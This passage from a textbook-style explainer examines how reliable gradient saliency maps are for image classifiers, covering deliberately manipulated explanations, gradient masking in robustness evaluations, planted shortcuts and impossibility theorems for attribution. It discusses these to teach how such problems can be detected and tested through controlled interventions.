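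A trained network is unlikely to contain exactly this ripple. But its loss gradient is close to zero on images it classifies confidently, so small irregularities left over from training can dominate the gradient. Measuring the slope with steps of several sizes, from a fraction of a grey level to the size of the corruption, would reveal this problem.

Ordinary differences in training can also have a large effect on gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. One network, trained with a penalty on large gradients, was 76.6% accurate. Another, trained to be a worse model of what pictures look like, was 74.9% accurate. They then used each network's raw-score gradients to change random starting images towards chosen classes. A separate classifier assigned the intended class to 80% of the first network's images and 16% of the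 second's. Part of this difference may come from a component of the raw-score gradients that cancels out of the loss.

The choice of map can also change which model looks more stable. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning, using only images that all the classifiers got right both times. They measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped, where 1 means no change. The network InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 with a map called LayerCAM (0.78 against 0.70), but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.64 against 0.69). Both methods use a network's internal layers, so the result doesn't show how stable loss gradients are, but it is a good reason to repeat a comparison with a second kind of map.

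### Models altered to mislead

A developer can also change a model's maps on purpose. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of the score is (0.9, 0.1), which reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes paid as an input. Every applicant pays 40% of their income in tax, so the expression

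$$1000\,(0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes})$$

is zero for all of them. Adding it to the score changes no decision, but the gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender now seems irrelevant.

There are many ways to change a model's gradient without changing its answers on photographs, because the pixels in photographs are not independent. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a dog's coat are equal in every photograph. Adding a large multiple of their difference to a class score would not change the model's answers on photographs, but it would add a large positive value to the score's gradient at one pixel and an equally large negative value at the other.

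Anders and colleagues prove a general version. If the data vary in only $d$ of the $D$ possible directions, then for any classifier and any chosen picture, there is a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the data but has a gradient close to the picture. With the gradient and the picture suitably scaled, the mean squared difference between them is at most $d/D$. If CIFAR-10 photographs varied in 100 of their 3,072 possible directions, this bound would be about 0.03.

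Networks were retrained to keep their original outputs while making the raw-score gradient resemble the number 42. Their maps for test pictures clearly showed a "42", and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the image also gave misleading maps for the same altered network.

The proposed remedy keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. The researchers estimated these directions from similar training images or, for CIFAR-10, from an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. After filtering, the gradient maps of the original and altered networks looked alike.

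For someone studying corruptions, however, this filter can remove important information. The network with the added ripple pattern is now sensitive to fine grain, and its unfiltered gradient shows this correctly, but the gradient misrepresents how the network classifies clean photographs. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered maps can reveal possible manipulation, but testing both networks on slightly noisy pictures shows more directly whether they behave alike.

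More recent papers found the same problem in other models and explanation methods. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted changes to CLIP's explanation maps that left its predictions intact. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) used classifiers that base their decisions on a protected attribute but behave differently away from the data, which causes two popular explanation methods to attribute the decisions to harmless features. The paper also proposes a quality score that always rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones.

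### Gradient masking

A model can also have small or uninformative gradients without being robust, a problem called gradient masking. Attacks that follow these gradients fail, so the model looks safer than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three causes in defended models: steps that software can't differentiate properly, randomness that changes the gradient each time it is computed, and very long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven depended on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

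Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one marked ballot, a ResNet-20's scores were about 49 for "mark" and −49 for "no mark", so the software rounded the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. This made $p_c-t_c$ zero for both classes. Each class score's contribution to the loss gradient is multiplied by that difference, so the whole gradient was zero.

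The researchers attacked the networks by following either the cross-entropy gradient or the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which doesn't suffer from this rounding. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks under attack:

| Training marks | Attack follows | Limit 4/255 | Limit 16/255 | Limit 64/255 | Limit 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
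| Clear only | Score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 17% | 65% | 65% | 64% |
| Clear and ambiguous | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A limit of 255/255 lets the attacker turn an empty bubble into a full one, so 100% accuracy at that limit means the attack failed. The rise in accuracy from 17% to 65% also suggests a faulty attack, because giving an attacker more freedom should never help the model. The network trained on clear marks withstood small changes even under the better attack, so a zero gradient is not evidence of fragility either.

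Masked gradients can look meaningful to people. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a network that takes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Changing a blank image along the network's gradient towards "cat" produced cat-like features. Under AutoAttack, the network was 62% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

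The researchers plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of images and found sharp spikes that would trap any attack that follows the gradient. They then averaged gradients over many random runs and attacked a version of the network with a simpler rule for combining predictions. The images altered by this attack also fooled the original network. These and other improvements to the attack reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

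They also tested the original attack on a modified network in which every picture has a misclassified neighbour by design. A good attack should find one every time, but the original succeeded on only 60% of pictures. Attacks can also contain mistakes, such as a bug in an early version of the 2024 study that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The researchers now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program.

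To look for masking, Athalye and colleagues suggest asking whether:

- an attack with one step beats an attack with many
- an attack without access to the gradient beats one that uses it
- random search finds damaging changes that the gradient attack missed
- accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the picture without limit
- a larger limit fails to make the attack more successful

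A "yes" to any of these questions suggests that the gradient is unreliable. Gradient masking can occur even without these signs, but it doesn't protect a model from fog, because fog doesn't depend on the gradient.

### Where the model is sensitive and what it uses there

A large gradient on a dog's muzzle shows that small changes to those pixels affect the loss, but it doesn't show whether the model is using the muzzle's outline, colour, fur texture or brightness. To test how well gradient maps reveal what a model uses, researchers train it on pictures containing a planted shortcut, an irrelevant feature that predicts the class.

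*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook that an AI model wrote from course notes, includes a small experiment with two networks. The first learned to distinguish cats from cars using 300 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. The second learned from the same pictures, but with a white 5×5-pixel square in the top-left corner of every car picture.

| Network | Accuracy without square | Accuracy with square |
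|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the square on cars | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The test then recorded how often a map's brightest point fell inside the square's location, which covers about 2% of the picture. The saliency map used the gradient of a raw score.

| Network and test pictures | Saliency map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with square | 0% | 0% |
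| Trained with the square, with square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square, without square | 56% | 92% |

When the white square was in the corner, both maps located it almost every time. When it was absent, the saliency map still peaked in that corner on 56% of pictures. That is reasonable, because adding white there could change the network's output. But the saliency map alone doesn't show whether the network responds to a white square, a sharp edge or just a bright corner.

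The drop in accuracy from 98% to 63% is the evidence that the network relied on the square. Replacing the square with a black square, a grey one and a white circle in turn would show which of its properties mattered. The experiment was an easy test for the maps because it involved one small network and one very visible shortcut, and the tester knew where to look.

Maps are less useful when people don't know what shortcut to expect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to depend on planted shortcuts and found that three types of explanation, including saliency maps, were ineffective when the shortcut was unknown to the person using them. The explanations were least effective for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Maps also sometimes highlighted a shortcut that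 the model was not using.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It introduces a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be able to do so. The example of background blur is relevant to corruptions because blur can be spread over much of the picture, so a map may show no single bright spot. Blurring and sharpening the background would directly test whether the model relies on it.

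### What the impossibility theorems cover

Mathematical results also limit what some maps can show. The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's value depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which divides the output among features by testing many combinations of them. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

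Integrated Gradients can assign a pixel the same value in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in its brightness. Suppose an image has one pixel, with brightness 0.5, and the baseline is black (0). Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at black to 1 at brightness 0.5, and keeps rising. Model B's output rises from 0 at black to 1.5 at brightness 0.25, then falls steadily, reaching 1 at 0.5. Integrated Gradients assigns the pixel a value of 1 in both models, because completeness requires the value to equal the change in output from the baseline. But brightening the pixel slightly raises A's output and lowers B's. The gradient distinguishes the two models, since it is +2 for A and −2 for B.

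The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose a user wants to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an image, and relies only on a complete and linear map. Let sensitivity be the worst-case chance of recognizing the first behaviour, and specificity the worst-case chance of recognizing the second. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

which a coin toss also achieves. The proof needs a set of possible models rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can be, and a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest. One can then bend a model's output far from the image until the map has any desired value, without affecting its behaviour nearby.

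This is a worst-case result, so these maps may still be informative for the models that training produces. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a complete and linear method gives the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time even in a simple family of one-variable models.

The plain gradient can provably distinguish, perfectly, a model that is nearly insensitive to a feature from one that is clearly sensitive to it, if the changes to the image are small enough. There is no such guarantee for changes as large as fog.

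In experiments on three sets of small images, researchers changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether the gradient and other methods could predict the direction of the effect, or whether the pixel mattered more than most. The gradient did no better than the other methods, and all of them were close to random guessing. Results were similar for changes between 1% and 50%. With changes below 1%, rounding hid any effect, so numerical error may explain some of the failure.

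Their alternative is to change the input many times and record the output. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, and a tester wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. With $n$ random tests of one feature, the chance of detecting it is at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

The researchers calculate that, with $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, a 90% chance takes about 20,000 tests for ten pixels at once. The formula gives only five tests for a single feature. Fog changes every pixel, but its thickness can be treated as a single feature. Testing a known corruption therefore takes few tests, but searching every possible combination of pixel changes is infeasible.

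### What gradients are good for

The plain gradient still has advantages. One backward pass gives the slope for every pixel value, while measuring the slopes by changing one value at a time would take an extra run for each. The gradient also needs no baseline, and each slope is exact for a small enough change.

The gradient is also unaffected by some arbitrary choices that change other maps, such as the range of pixel values. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that classified handwritten digits identically, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps were identical, but maps that multiplied the gradient by the image differed, as did Integrated Gradients maps with a baseline of zero.

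These properties make gradients useful for choosing what to test. If a map keeps peaking in an empty corner of the image, a researcher can paste different patches there. If the gradient is strong at low frequencies, coarse noise is a sensible test. A few seconds of computation can narrow down thousands of possible experiments, but someone still has to run the ones that are chosen.

### Matching claims to interventions

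The experiment should change one thing at a time and include a control, such as a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of a raw score.

| Claim about the model | Intervention that tests it |
|---|---|
| Fog will hurt it more than noise will | Add both at several strengths, matched by a stated rule, and measure loss and accuracy |
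| It is more sensitive to coarse damage than to fine damage | Add noise of equal energy in one frequency band at a time |
| It resists adversarial attacks | Attack it with several losses and with a search that uses no gradients, then raise the limit until accuracy reaches zero |
| It recognises the dog by its face | Cover the face, then cover an equal area elsewhere |
| It uses the texture of the fur | Change the texture and keep the outline, then do the reverse |
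| It relies on a shortcut | Add the shortcut to pictures of other classes and remove it from pictures that have it |
| Two models work in the same way | Compare their answers on corrupted and altered pictures as well as clean ones |
| Its map reflects what it has learned | Randomise its weights and see whether the map changes |
| It uses the same features as people | Remove the same feature for both and compare which pictures each gets wrong |
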